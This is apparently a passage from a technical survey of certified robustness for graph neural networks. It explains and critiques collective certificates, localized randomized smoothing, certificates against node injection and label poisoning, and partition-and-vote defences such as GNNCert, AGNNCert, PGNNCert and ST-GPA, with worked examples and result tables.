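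Lai and colleagues state a theorem that the guarantee still holds with any filter that depends only on the noisy graph. As stated, the theorem is false, because it treats shares of the counted votes as shares of all the votes. Suppose the noise flips one pair with probability 0.3, the attacker changes that pair, and the filter keeps half of the copies. Of the counted votes, 80% are for class $y$ and 20% for class $c$. The theorem certifies this prediction because 80% exceeds the 78.6% threshold.

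But the votes for $y$, 40% of all copies, may all come from copies that agree with the clean graph at this pair, and the votes for $c$, 10% of all copies, from copies that differ from it. In that case, the attack makes the copies that vote for $y$ $3/7$ as common and those that vote for $c$ $7/3$ times as common. Class $y$ then gets 17% of the votes and $c$ gets 23%, so the prediction changes.

A valid version would count each discarded copy as a vote for no class and compute each class's share over all copies. The filter could still help by removing votes for the runner-up, but only slightly at large radii. At a deletion rate of 0.8, a certificate for 20 deletions requires a lead of 98.8% of all copies, so a filter that discards more than about 1.2% of them makes the certificate impossible.

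## Certifying many nodes at once

Each certificate so far covers a single prediction. Certifying each node separately and counting the certificates does bound how many predictions an attacker can change across a graph, but the bound is far too pessimistic because it lets the attacker change the graph differently for each node. In a citation graph, for example, changing one prediction may require deleting citations among physics papers, while changing another requires deleting citations among biology papers. If the attacker's budget covers either attack but not both, at least one of the two predictions will stay the same, but the count includes neither because each can be changed on its own.

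In reality the attacker has to settle on a single graph, from which the model labels all the nodes. *Collective Robustness Certificates* gave the first guarantee for this situation. Let $g_n(G)$ be the class that the model predicts for node $n$, let $\mathbb T$ be the set of nodes the attacker wants to hit, and let $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

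$$\min_{\tilde G \in \mathcal Q}\ \sum_{n \in \mathbb T} \mathbf 1\big[g_n(\tilde G) = g_n(G)\big]\ \ \ge\ \ \sum_{n \in \mathbb T}\ \min_{\tilde G \in \mathcal Q}\ \mathbf 1\big[g_n(\tilde G) = g_n(G)\big].$$

A collective certificate is a lower bound on the number of predictions that survive the worst single attack. Certifying each node separately and counting the certified nodes can underestimate this number, because each node may have a different worst graph. Even if an exact verifier checks every node, the count includes only predictions that survive every allowed attack.

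### Dividing one budget among receptive fields

The method relies on receptive fields. In a two-layer GNN, edges far from node $n$ have no influence on its prediction, so an attacker who deletes them wastes that part of his budget as far as $n$ is concerned. (For a GCN, the receptive field has to include the edges that lead out of the two-step neighbourhood, because deleting one changes the degree of a node inside it.)

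Let $p_n$ be the smallest number of deletions for which node $n$ has no certificate, which is its certified radius plus one. If the attacker deletes fewer than $p_n$ edges inside the receptive field of $n$, the prediction at $n$ stays the same, however many edges the attacker deletes elsewhere. This is because restoring the edges deleted outside the field does not change the prediction at $n$, and it leaves a graph with fewer than $p_n$ deletions, which the certificate covers.

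The attacker's problem is now to spread one budget over many overlapping fields. Let $b_e$ be 1 if he deletes edge $e$, let $\psi_{ne}$ be 1 if $e$ lies in the receptive field of $n$, and let $t_n$ be 1 if node $n$ loses its guarantee. All three are 0 otherwise. With a global budget of $B$ deletions, the number of predictions certain to survive is

$$\min_{b,\,t}\ |\mathbb T| - \sum_{n \in \mathbb T} t_n \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_e \psi_{ne}\, b_e \ge p_n t_n \ \text{ for all } n, \qquad \sum_e b_e \le B .$$

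The first constraint lets $t_n$ equal 1 only if at least $p_n$ deletions fall inside the field of $n$. This can overstate what the attacker can do, since those deletions may be harmless. The result is therefore a lower bound even if the radii are exact.

Any certificate that gives a radius for each node can supply the $p_n$. *Collective Robustness Certificates* used both randomized smoothing with separate flip rates and the convex relaxation for feature changes. Chen and colleagues point out that their polyhedra bounds could also supply them.

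Take three nodes whose receptive fields have no edge in common. Each has a certificate for one deletion, so $p_n = 2$, and the attacker may delete three edges in total. Separate counting gives zero, because no certificate covers three deletions. The attacker, however, can divide his deletions in only three ways, apart from the order of the nodes:

| Deletions in the three fields | Nodes without a guarantee |
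|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The attacker can break at most one prediction, so at least two of the three are certain to survive. But if the receptive fields of two nodes shared two edges, deleting those edges could break both predictions, and only one node would remain certified.

Integer programs can take very long to solve on a real graph, so *Collective Robustness Certificates* relaxes this one by letting the variables take any value between 0 and 1. The attacker can then break half a node. In the example, he spends two deletions on one node and the third on half of another, which leaves 1.5 nodes. The true number of surviving nodes is a whole number no smaller than 1.5, so it is at least two, which is the same bound the integer program gives here.

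The same constraints give a rough bound without a solver. If no edge lies in more than $k$ receptive fields and every $p_n$ is at least $p$, then $B$ deletions count at most $kB$ times across the fields, so the attacker can break at most $kB/p$ nodes. In the example, the bound is $1 \cdot 3/2 = 1.5$. The collective certificate is thus strongest on sparse graphs, where each edge influences few predictions.

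If an attacker can make several kinds of change, a single number $p_n$ cannot describe when a node loses its certificate. A node might lose it after three deleted words, two deleted edges, or one of each. The program stores all these minimal combinations and lets the attacker break the node only if the changes in the node's receptive field reach at least one of them. A search that starts from zero changes and works outwards needs to run only once, because the combinations it finds can be reused for every budget.

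### How tight the bound is

With smoothing certificates as input, the integer program gives the best bound possible from the vote shares and receptive fields alone. *Collective Robustness Certificates* proves this by construction. For each node broken by the attack that the program finds, the proof uses the worst-case classifier from the smoothing proof, with its output depending only on the changed entries inside that node's receptive field. These classifiers have the same vote shares and receptive fields as the real model, and the attack leaves exactly as many nodes unbroken as the program computed.

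The relaxed program loses some of this tightness. On a smoothed GCN for Cora, the certified ratios from the two programs differed by at most 4% for deleted words and 4.3% for deleted edges. The comparison stops at budgets of about ten changes because the integer program's running time had grown from under a second to 64 hours for edges and 94 hours for words. The experiments below all use the relaxed program, which takes seconds for one kind of change on graphs of this size.

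The 99% confidence now has to hold for all $N$ estimated vote shares at once, so *Collective Robustness Certificates* allows each an error probability of only $0.01/N$.

### What a radius of 351 means

On Citeseer, the average certifiable radius against deleted words rose from 7.18 with separate counting to 351.73 with the collective certificate. Both figures come from the same smoothed GCN and the same votes. The measure is

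$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_r r\,\omega(r)}{\sum_r \omega(r)},$$

where $\omega(r)$ is the certified ratio at a global budget of $r$ changes. This is an average over budgets, weighted by the certified ratio, and not the average radius of a node. If the certified ratio fell in a straight line to zero, $\bar r$ would be one third of the budget at which it got there, so a value of 351.73 would correspond to a line that ends near 1,055 deletions.

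The budget applies to the whole graph. Citeseer has 2,110 papers, so 352 deletions amount to one word for every six papers. The result does not mean that any one paper withstands 351 deleted words. Against an attacker who concentrates on a single paper and its neighbours, the guarantee is the same as before. The collective certificate also does not identify which papers keep their predicted labels, since that depends on the attack. It is useful to someone who needs most of the labels to be stable, for example to estimate what share of accounts is fraudulent, but not to the owner of one particular account.

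The increase was similar on other graphs and with a different input certificate. Reuters and WebKB are graphs of text documents with fewer than 900 nodes each.

| Graph | Change | Input certificate | Separate | Collective | Collective radius per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | words deleted | smoothing | 7.18 | 351.73 | 0.17 |
| Reuters | words deleted | smoothing | 6.54 | 265.62 | 0.31 |
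| WebKB | words deleted | smoothing | 8.08 | 309.32 | 0.35 |
| Citeseer | words added | convex relaxation | 17.12 | 971.36 | 0.46 |

In the last row, the attacker may add at most 21 words to any one paper, and the guarantee covers an ordinary, robustly trained GCN instead of a smoothed one.

Certifying nodes collectively can also change which graph looks most robust. Cora-ML had the highest certified ratios when nodes were counted separately, but PubMed had the highest under the collective certificate. Size probably explains part of this difference, since a thousand deletions amount to one for every three papers in Cora-ML but only one for every twenty in PubMed.

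The choice of model still matters, because better individual certificates lead to better collective ones. On Cora-ML, the certified ratio against 21 deleted words was 76.9% for a smoothed GCN. It was 88.3% for a GNN that replaces the average of the neighbours' vectors with a soft version of their medoid, which is the most central vector. RGCN reached only 74%, even though it was designed as a defence against attacks.

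### Deleted edges and local budgets

The flaw in separate counting is clearest for edge deletions. The experiments on Cora-ML used noise that deletes each edge with probability 0.4. With a million samples at the required confidence, even a unanimous vote certifies a node against at most 11 deletions. Separate counting therefore gives a certified ratio of zero at any global budget of 12 or more deletions. The collective certificate still gave a positive certified ratio when the attacker could delete 1,000 of the graph's 7,981 edges.

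Local budgets raised the ratio further. At 1,000 deletions, limiting the attacker to one deletion per node more than doubled it. The smoothing certificate does not account for local budgets, but the collective program can add one as a linear constraint because its variables represent where the changes are.

The number of nodes under the attacker's control can be limited in the same way. The attacker chooses the nodes, and every edge he deletes must touch one of them. *Collective Robustness Certificates* tested this with a local budget of 16 deletions per node, which hardly restricts him, since only about 5% of the nodes in Cora-ML have more than 16 edges. As the global budget grew, the certified ratio fell and then stayed constant above zero. With ten nodes, for example, the attacker can delete at most 160 edges, so raising the global budget above 160 has no effect.

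When words and edges could both be deleted, the gain was smaller but still large. At a certified ratio of 50%, separate counting covered up to 6 deleted words, while the collective certificate covered up to 39.

### Why added edges defeat the method

A deletion can only shrink a receptive field, but an added edge can extend it to any node in the graph. For example, one new edge between paper $t$ and a distant paper $m$ puts $m$ and its neighbours into the receptive field of $t$. The fields must be fixed before the program searches for the worst attack, so each field has to contain everything that could influence the prediction on any allowed graph. If the attacker may add edges freely, each field is the entire graph, and every change counts against every node. In the rough bound above, $k$ then equals the number of nodes, and the collective certificate is no better than separate counting.

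The paper responds that edge additions are inherently harder to certify and less relevant in practice. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on the application. For example, a certificate against edge deletions does not help a platform that wants to know whether its current predictions will hold when fake accounts start following real ones.

The method also fails for models without a small receptive field, even if the edges never change. APPNP spreads its scores over the whole graph, so *Collective Robustness Certificates* had to keep only the 64 largest weights for each node. A GCN with six layers has a similar problem, since six steps reach most of Citeseer.

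### More noise for distant parts of the graph

APPNP's prediction for a node depends on the whole graph, but much more on nearby nodes than on distant ones. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, use this difference by smoothing each node's prediction with its own noise distribution, which alters nearby features a little and distant ones a lot. This preserves the information the model needs most and gives strong protection against distant changes with little loss of accuracy.

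On graphs, their implementation covers changes to words but not to edges. It divides the papers into five clusters and, for each target, ranks the clusters by their number of edges to the target's own cluster. The noise deletes words at the lowest rate in the most closely connected cluster and at up to 95% in the least connected. The edges stay fixed, so an attacker cannot manipulate the clusters.

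With so many different rates, the usual count of likelihood regions grows exponentially. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore average the model's class scores over the noisy copies instead of counting votes, and use only the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the predicted class's score. An attack can move the mean far only if the scores vary a lot or the attack changes the noise distribution a lot. The resulting certificate has the form

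$$\sum_{\text{changed words } d} w_d \ <\ \ln\left(1 + \frac{(\mu - \frac12)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The weight $w_d$ depends on the noise at word $d$. If the noise deletes words with probability $p_-$ and adds them with probability $p_+$, the weights are

$$w^{\text{deleted}} = \ln\left(\frac{(1-p_+)^2}{p_-} + \frac{p_+^2}{1-p_-}\right), \qquad w^{\text{added}} = \ln\left(\frac{(1-p_-)^2}{p_+} + \frac{p_-^2}{1-p_+}\right).$$

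Suppose the predicted class has a mean score of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so that the right-hand side is 2.09. With $p_+ = 0.01$, the certificate covers the following attacks:

| Where the attacker changes words | Weight, deleted | Deletions covered | Weight, added | Additions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closest cluster, $p_- = 0.75$ | 0.27 | 7 | 1.92 | 1 |
| most distant cluster, $p_- = 0.95$ | 0.033 | 63 | 0.15 | 13 |

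An attacker who wants to change this prediction efficiently has to use the budget nearby, where it has little effect on predictions in distant clusters. The collective program stays the same, except that these weights replace the zeros and ones that marked receptive fields. A strict receptive field is the special case in which everything outside it has a weight of zero.

With APPNP on Citeseer, the average certifiable radius against deleted words was up to three times as large under localized smoothing as under uniform smoothing. This radius is the area under the certified-accuracy curve, so it is not comparable with the 351.73 above. The best localized models were also about seven percentage points more accurate than any uniformly smoothed model. They used only 100,000 samples per prediction, because the 500,000 samples that uniform smoothing used for every node were split among five noise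 distributions.

Locality explains only part of the improvement. Even with uniform noise, the certificate based on mean and variance beat the older smoothing certificate against deletions. The collective program improved the results further, mainly at budgets of five or more deletions.

Results were more mixed in other settings. On Cora-ML, Schuchardt and colleagues could raise the average radius against deletions by 20% by giving up 2.8 points of accuracy, or by at least 50% by giving up 8.6 points. For a six-layer GCN on Citeseer, some radii against deletions were at least 50% larger, and accuracy was up to four points higher.

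Gains against added words were smaller, and some uniformly smoothed models did better on Cora-ML and with the six-layer GCN. This is because, at these noise rates, an added word in the closest cluster has seven times the weight of a deleted one (see the table above). Raising $p_+$ would lower that weight but also fill sparse abstracts with random words.

### Letting the attacker choose the paths

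Injected nodes bring new edges, so fixed receptive fields don't help against them either. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the new edges variables in the optimization problem. It uses the same attacker and noise as node-aware bi-smoothing. The attacker adds $\rho$ nodes with a limited number of edges each, and the noise deletes edges with probability $p_e$ and nodes with probability $p_n$.

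Let $s = (1-p_e)(1-p_n)$. For a two-layer GNN, if $m_1$ direct edges and $m_2$ two-step paths lead from injected nodes to the target, the probability that any of their messages arrives is at most

$$1 - (1-s)^{m_1}(1-s^2)^{m_2}.$$

As with message interception, the prediction is safe if this value is less than half the winning class's lead. Taking logarithms turns this into a condition on a weighted count of paths, which fits into an integer program.

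For example, with $p_e = 0.9$ and $p_n = 0.8$, $s$ is 0.02. Breaking a unanimous prediction then takes 35 direct edges, and a two-step path counts about one fiftieth as much as a direct edge. An attacker who injects 140 nodes with four edges each has 560 edges, enough to break 16 such predictions. Paths through the targets' neighbours may let the attacker break a few more.

The remaining difficulty is that injected nodes can link to each other, so a two-step path through a second injected node depends on two unknown edges. The standard relaxation adds a variable for every such pair of edges, or about $\rho^2$ per target. Lai and colleagues noticed that it is enough to know how many other injected nodes each injected node links to, which reduces the number of variables to about $\rho$ per target. With 160 injected nodes, this cut the solving time from about 1,000 seconds to under 90 and gave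 better bounds.

They tested the method on 100 random test papers that the smoothed model classified correctly. The table gives the share of these papers with a guarantee, using $p_n = 0.8$ on Citeseer, $p_n = 0.9$ on Cora-ML, and $p_e = 0.9$ on both. Injected nodes had up to four edges on Citeseer and up to six on Cora-ML.

| Graph and method | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes | 140 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
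| Citeseer, separate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Citeseer, collective, standard relaxation | 97.0% | 92.0% | 82.0% | 73.0% |
| Citeseer, collective, custom relaxation | 97.0% | 93.0% | 86.2% | 81.2% |
| Cora-ML, separate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cora-ML, collective, custom relaxation | 97.8% | 94.8% | 90.0% | 86.2% |

The separate certificate drops from 100% to zero because it requires all injected edges to disappear in more than half of the noisy copies, and this condition fails for every target at once.

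At small budgets, the collective method does worse because its relaxation lets the attacker break fractions of nodes. Twenty injected nodes can give a target at most 20 direct edges, too few to break a unanimous prediction on Citeseer, but in the relaxed program this still counts as more than half a broken node. When Lai and colleagues solved the integer program for up to 12 injected nodes, the certified ratio hardly fell, while with the relaxation it fell by about 5%. Both certificates use the same smoothed model, so a user can compute both and keep the better result.

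These percentages are less impressive compared with an MLP, whose correct predictions all survive any number of injected nodes. If only 81.2% of the smoothed model's correct predictions are certified, its clean accuracy would have to be 23% higher than the MLP's, in relative terms, to match the MLP's certified accuracy. Lai and colleagues again required only that clean accuracy be no worse than an MLP's.

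The noise again leaves most papers isolated. On Citeseer, it deletes all of the target's edges in at least 80% of the copies, so no injected node can reach the target in those copies. Even an unlimited number of injected nodes can therefore shift at most 20% of the votes, and a lead of more than 40 percentage points guarantees the prediction without any optimization. The path-based bound does not account for this because it treats the paths to a target as independent.

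The method handles only two-layer GNNs. A third layer would add products of three unknown edges, for which Lai and colleagues have not yet developed a relaxation.

### One poisoned training set

The case for a collective certificate is even stronger for poisoning. A model usually trains once, and all its predictions depend on the same training data, so the attacker has to choose one set of changes for all of them. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* computes the worst case for flipped training labels with a single mixed-integer program. The program has a binary variable for each label and constraints that only the model trained on those labels satisfies. The result is exact for infinitely wide networks and holds with high probability for sufficiently wide finite ones.

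On the Karate Club graph, a small social network, flipping the single most damaging label reduced a GCN's accuracy by 50%. Removing the ReLU from the GCN made it much more robust.

The collective certificate also showed that the certified ratio of most architectures stops falling over a range of intermediate attacker budgets, where a few more flips gain the attacker almost nothing. This pattern appeared on every dataset in the study, and attacks had not shown it.

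An exact answer requires a program that grows with the number of training labels. Gosch and colleagues put the practical limit at 100 to 200 labels, which is fewer than their smallest benchmark graph has.

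## Splitting the graph and taking a vote

Exact programs for label poisoning scale only to a few hundred labels. Voting scales much further and works against attacks made before or after training. The defender divides the edges of the graph among many parts, classifies the target once from each part, and predicts the class with the most votes. Each edge belongs to only one part, so an attacker who changes one edge can change at most one vote.

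A hash function assigns each edge to a part. It turns text, such as the ID numbers of the two papers an edge joins, into a large whole number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. With 800 parts, the remainder after dividing this number by 800 determines the edge's part. An edge's part must not depend on the other edges. If the defender split the graph into communities instead, one new edge could shift the boundaries and move hundreds of edges to other parts.

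### Half the lead

Suppose 800 parts vote on a paper, with 460 votes for physics, 220 for biology and 120 for other classes. With one edge, an attacker can at most turn one physics vote into a biology vote, which cuts the lead of 240 by two. After 119 such changes physics still leads by 341 to 339, and after 120 the two classes are tied. Ties usually go to the class that comes first in a fixed list, so the radius is 120 if physics comes before biology and 119 if it comes after.

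In general, if class $y$ wins with $n_y$ votes, the radius is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - \max_{c \ne y}\big(n_c + \mathbf 1[c < y]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\mathbf 1[c<y]$ is 1 if $c$ comes before $y$ in the list and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most half the number of parts, or 400 here. Replacing one edge with another counts as two changes, because the old and new edges may belong to different parts.

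Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *GNNCert* that the votes alone cannot justify a larger radius. However, the formula in their theorem can give a radius that is one too large. For a lead of 241 votes, it can give 121 where their proof supports only 120, and after 121 changes biology would be ahead by one vote.

Randomized smoothing estimates its vote from a sample. With a fixed split, all 800 parts are counted, so the guarantee holds with certainty instead of 99% confidence. A fixed split also needs far fewer runs. If 30 random copies all agree, the 99.9% lower bound on the true share is only 79%, which at a flip rate of 30% is just enough to certify one changed edge. If 30 parts all agree, the certified radius is 14 or 15. The guarantee is certain only if the same part always produces the same vote, so when the defender trains a separate model on each part, any random step in training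 must use a fixed seed.

### Whole graphs

GNNCert, by Xia and colleagues, certifies graph classifiers against attacks made after training. It divides the graph into subgraphs in one of three ways, depending on what the attacker may change, and one trained classifier labels them all. The table uses the default of 30 groups, and $r$ is the number of votes that can be altered without changing the predicted label.

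| Division | Each subgraph keeps | Subgraphs | Changes certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| by edges | all nodes and features, one group of edges | 30 | $r$ edges |
| by features | all edges, the features of one group of nodes | 30 | all features of $r$ nodes |
| by both | one group of edges, the features of one group of nodes | 900 | $r/30$ edges or $r/30$ nodes |

In the last row, each group of edges appears in 30 subgraphs, so one changed edge can alter 30 votes. A unanimous vote among 900 subgraphs therefore certifies no more changes than a unanimous vote among 30, and each subgraph contains much less information.

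The classifier also trains on subgraphs, which improves its votes. Xia and colleagues found that accuracy without an attack was at most 3% below that of an ordinary classifier on six of eight datasets, and up to 15% lower on the other two. On the MUTAG molecules, certified accuracy against one changed edge was 92%.

That figure may depend little on the graph structure. A typical MUTAG molecule has about 20 bonds, and spreading them over 30 parts leaves about 15 parts with no bonds. These parts all contain the same unconnected atoms, so the classifier gives the same vote for each. About half of the votes therefore depend only on the list of atoms, and no change to the existing bonds can affect them. Xia and colleagues do not report how accurate a classifier would be if it ignored the bonds.

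Another MUTAG result is hard to explain. With the number of parts set to 0.3 times the number of atoms, the reported certified accuracy against five changed edges is 54%. Certifying a molecule against five changes requires at least ten votes, and so at least 34 atoms, but MUTAG molecules have 18 on average.

GNNCert beat three sampling methods in most comparisons. It was also faster, taking 8 seconds to test the MUTAG molecules while the others took 25 to 48. But Xia and colleagues ran Bojchevski and colleagues' method with both flip rates at 30%, which removes its main advantage. The comparison therefore shows that voting beats smoothing with uniform flips, but leaves open whether it beats well-tuned smoothing.

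The same idea can protect explanations of a prediction. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) uses voting to guarantee that the edges an explanation method marks as important stay largely the same when an attacker changes a limited number of edges.

### Edges, nodes and features in one budget

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) extended voting to attackers who change edges, add or delete nodes, and rewrite node features, all at once. The method also covers node classification and needs only one division of the graph. It works because a node without edges cannot influence any other node in a GNN.

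With the edge-based division, the links of a fake account with 50 links fall into at most 50 parts. The account is isolated in every other part, so it can alter at most 50 votes, whatever its features are. Likewise, changing the features of an existing node can alter at most as many votes as the node has edges. A radius of 120 therefore covers two fake accounts with 50 links each, but not three.

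The node-based division removes this dependence on the number of links. It treats each edge between $u$ and $v$ as two one-way edges and uses the hash of $u$'s number to choose one part for all the edges that leave $u$, so whatever $u$ sends to other nodes arrives only in that part. A radius of 120 then covers 120 fake accounts, however many links they have.

Under this division, changing an undirected edge between $u$ and $v$ can alter two parts, one for each direction, but it still changes at most one vote for any given target. If the two parts differ, only $v$ receives anything new in $u$'s part, and $v$ has no outgoing edges there to pass it on. Likewise, only $u$ receives anything new in $v$'s part, and it has no outgoing edges there.

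Li and Wang overlook a gap in their guarantee. They state it for any target node, but the target's own features appear in every part, so an attacker who rewrites them can change every vote. Their motivating example is a fake user who edits his profile to avoid detection, but the certificate for his own label does not cover that edit.

Both divisions cost little accuracy compared with an ordinary GCN:

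| Graph | GCN | Edge-based division | Node-based division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 73% | 70% | 68% |
| Citeseer | 66% | 65% | 67% |
| PubMed | 86% | 81% | 82% |
| Amazon-C | 81% | 76% | 76% |

Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy against 200 changes in node classification and about 60% against ten changes in graph classification. Certifying against 200 changes requires splitting the graph into at least 400 parts, more than either of their defaults, 30 and 300.

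The edge-based division did about as well as node-aware bi-smoothing against injected nodes with five edges each, and the node-based division did much better. Certification on Cora-ML took 7 seconds instead of 1,658. On the PROTEINS graphs, the method certified up to 15 combined changes to edges and features, compared with 7 for GNNCert.

The method also ran on a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products with 62 million co-purchase links. With the graph split into 80 parts, accuracy fell from 72% to 68%, and testing time rose from 1.1 seconds to 107.

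### Votes from papers without neighbours

These radii look far larger than those from other methods because a paper with few neighbours has none in most parts of the graph. If a paper has six neighbours and the graph is divided into 300 parts, its edges lie in at most six of them. In the other parts, of which there are at least 294, the GNN classifies the paper from its own words alone. AGNNCert uses the same trained GNN for every part, and an isolated paper looks the same in each of them, so these votes are all identical.

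The winner is therefore the class that the GNN predicts for the paper when given no edges. The lead is at least 288 votes and the radius at least 143, regardless of what the GNN has learned or which papers are the neighbours. The same argument applies to any node with fewer neighbours than half the number of parts. On Cora-ML, where papers have 5.6 neighbours on average, it applies to most papers even with 30 parts.

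For these nodes, AGNNCert is equivalent to a classifier that ignores edges. Running the trained GNN just once on each paper alone would give the same labels and a guarantee against any number of changed edges or injected nodes. The accuracies in the table above therefore mostly measure how well a GNN classifies papers without their citations. Even on the Amazon product graph, a product with the average number of links, about 50, is isolated in slightly more than half of the 80 parts.

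Li and Wang do not compare AGNNCert with an MLP. The MLPs that Gosch and colleagues trained were more accurate than AGNNCert on Cora-ML and Citeseer and less accurate on PubMed, but the training splits differ, so these results don't establish which is better. The argument above doesn't depend on this comparison, because the edge-blind classifier it describes is the same GNN with the same weights.

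### One model per part

Against poisoning, the defender trains a separate model on each part, because a single bad edge could influence a shared model's weights and so all of the votes. Levine and Feizi introduced this scheme for images in 2021 as Deep Partition Aggregation. With 1,000 parts of 50 images each, it reached 50% certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set against 392 flipped labels.

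*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) brought it to graphs with PGNNCert, which uses the same two divisions as AGNNCert. The radius is again half the lead. For node classification under the node-based division, though, a changed edge now counts twice, because it alters two parts and can affect the weights of the model trained on each.

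On Cora-ML, PGNNCert labelled 68% of test papers correctly without an attack, compared with 73% for a GCN. With 60 parts and the node-based division, certified accuracy was 58.8% at a budget of 25. By Li and colleagues' theorem, this budget covers 25 injected nodes or only 12 edges, though they describe it as 25 edges and nodes in total. They also tested the model beyond its certified budget. When Metattack, a standard poisoning attack, made 40 changes, accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%.

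PGNNCert also certifies graph classifiers against poisoned training graphs. On DD, a set of protein graphs, the edge-based division gave a certified accuracy of 57.8% against five changed edges and 33.0% against ten. Bagging, which trains each voting classifier on a random sample of the training graphs, gave 31.1% and 0%. But DD has only two classes, so always guessing the more common one would give at least 50% no matter how many edges were changed.

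Gosch and colleagues ran PGNNCert's published code on its own data splits and added a comparison with an MLP, which Li and colleagues had left out. With 60 parts, the node-based version had lower certified accuracy against edge changes than the MLP on every dataset, and Gosch and colleagues call the guarantee vacuous. They did not run the edge-based version, but they note that the two versions perform similarly. Their result is compatible with the finding that PGNNCert is nearly as accurate as a GCN and hard to attack, since the same is true of a model that ignores the edges.

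They also point out that its guarantee for changed features applies only to graph classification. In node classification, every node is in every part, so if an attacker rewrites the features of one labelled paper, every model trains on the altered version.

### Too few edges and labels to share

This kind of splitting works for image datasets because each part still contains many images. If the defender splits Cora-ML into 50 parts, each part has only about 160 citations, which can connect at most 320 papers, so almost nine in ten papers are isolated. Gosch and colleagues found that an ensemble of GCNs trained on such parts becomes less accurate than an MLP, which ignores the graph, at about 30 parts. With 30 parts, the vote can certify robustness to at most 15 changed edges, so plain splitting loses the accuracy gained from the graph before it can certify a useful number of changes.

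Dividing the graph into more parts also leaves fewer labels in each. If 843 papers have labels and the defender divides them among 80 parts, each part gets about ten labels to cover seven classes. The ensemble's accuracy is then close to 40%, while a single GCN trained on all the labels reaches 79%. With 100 parts, accuracy falls to just over 20%, and with more than 100, some parts have no labels.

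Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation (ST-GPA), the method of Gosch and colleagues, adds synthetic labels and edges to make up for those missing from each part. It creates them separately for each part, using only that part's share of the data and the data that the attacker cannot change. A poisoned label or edge may lead to many bad synthetic ones, but these all stay in the same part, so they can change at most one vote.

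The hash uses node features instead of node numbers. This is safe only if the features have not been tampered with, because a changed feature could move an edge to another part.

### Synthetic labels

When the attacker can only flip labels, each part keeps the whole graph and loses only most of the labels. ST-GPA first spreads the remaining labels along the edges by repeating

$$S \leftarrow \alpha\,D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}\,S + (1-\alpha)\,Y.$$

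Here $Y$ holds the known labels, $S$ holds a score for every node and class, and $\alpha$ is 0.9. For each class, ST-GPA assigns that class as a pseudo-label to the 50 nodes that score highest in it. On Cora-ML, this gives at most 350 pseudo-labels, alongside about ten real labels. ST-GPA then trains a GNN on all these labels, takes its 50 most confident predictions per class as further pseudo-labels, and trains again.

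The order matters. A GNN cannot learn much from ten labels, while label propagation has nothing to learn and can use the citations immediately.

Accuracy without an attack rose to about 80%, roughly that of a GCN trained without splitting. GCN, GAT and APPNP improved by similar amounts. Certified accuracy on Cora-ML rose from 20% to over 70% with NodeFormer, a newer type of model called a graph transformer. The method also worked on the much larger ogbn-arxiv graph.

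Defending against flipped training labels is the most convincing use of voting on graphs, because an MLP isn't automatically immune to them and each voter still uses all the real citations. The budgets are modest, though. On Cora-ML, a vote over 80 parts can certify robustness to at most 40 flips, or about 5% of the training labels. On PubMed, 500 parts can certify at most 250 flips, or about 4%.

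### Synthetic edges

To protect against poisoned edges, ST-GPA first trains a GNN on the few edges in a part. It then links pairs of papers that this GNN puts in the same class, starting with the pairs whose combined confidence is highest. For example, if three papers have confidences of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70 for physics, it links the first two before linking either to the third. A second GNN trains on the denser graph and casts the part's vote. Checking all pairs in every part would take too long, so the method sorts the papers in each class by confidence and generates only the pairs that could come next.

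Gosch and colleagues used 800 parts on Cora-ML and PubMed, enough in principle to certify up to 400 changed edges. Without an attack, the ensembles were typically 70% to 80% accurate, and their certified accuracy exceeded an MLP's over a range of budgets. Plain splitting on Cora-ML was less accurate than the MLP even without an attack. ST-GPA also did better than the MLP in the direct comparison with PGNNCert, although the certified budgets with 60 parts were very small.

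Beating an MLP does not show that the real edges contributed. With 800 parts, each part of Cora-ML contains about ten real citations. ST-GPA may add up to about 160,000 edges, twenty times as many as the original graph has. The GNN that selects them is trained on almost no citations, so it selects them mainly based on the papers' words and labels.

As with *AuditVotes*, a fairer baseline would be the same procedure run without any real citations, which changes to the edges could not affect. Gosch and colleagues do not report this test. They find that accuracy holds up well as the number of parts grows, and they call that number a "theoretically unbounded" source of robustness. But if there were many more parts than citations, most parts would contain no citations, and their votes would not depend on the edges.

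Experiments on synthetic graphs, however, suggest that the real edges do have some influence. Gosch and colleagues varied homophily, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. With 100 parts, the structure certificate began to help at 60% homophily and gave strong results above 70%. If the real edges had no influence, their homophily should hardly matter. Perhaps a few edges per part still help, but it is unclear how much of the gain on Cora-ML comes from them.

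The label certificate showed the same thresholds. Both repairs assume that linked nodes tend to share a class. In Cora, 81% of edges join nodes of the same class, but the assumption fails in networks where linked nodes tend to differ, such as those where fraudsters trade mostly with honest customers. ST-GPA would need other ways to create labels and edges for such networks.

### Both kinds of poisoning, and the cost

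ST-GPA can also divide labels and edges at the same time. Each part then has few of either, and the method alternates between adding edges and adding labels. With 250 parts on PubMed, each part starts with about 24 labels and 177 edges, enough for useful certificates. On the smaller graphs, Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten parts, and the guarantee hardly covered a single poisoned label or edge. The synthetic data still raised clean accuracy on these graphs by 15% to 20%.

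The cost grows in proportion to the number of parts. The following times are for a single older graphics card, with as many synthetic edges as original ones:

| Graph | Label training, per part | Edge training, per part | Edge training, 800 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 6.4 s | 1.9 s | 25 minutes |
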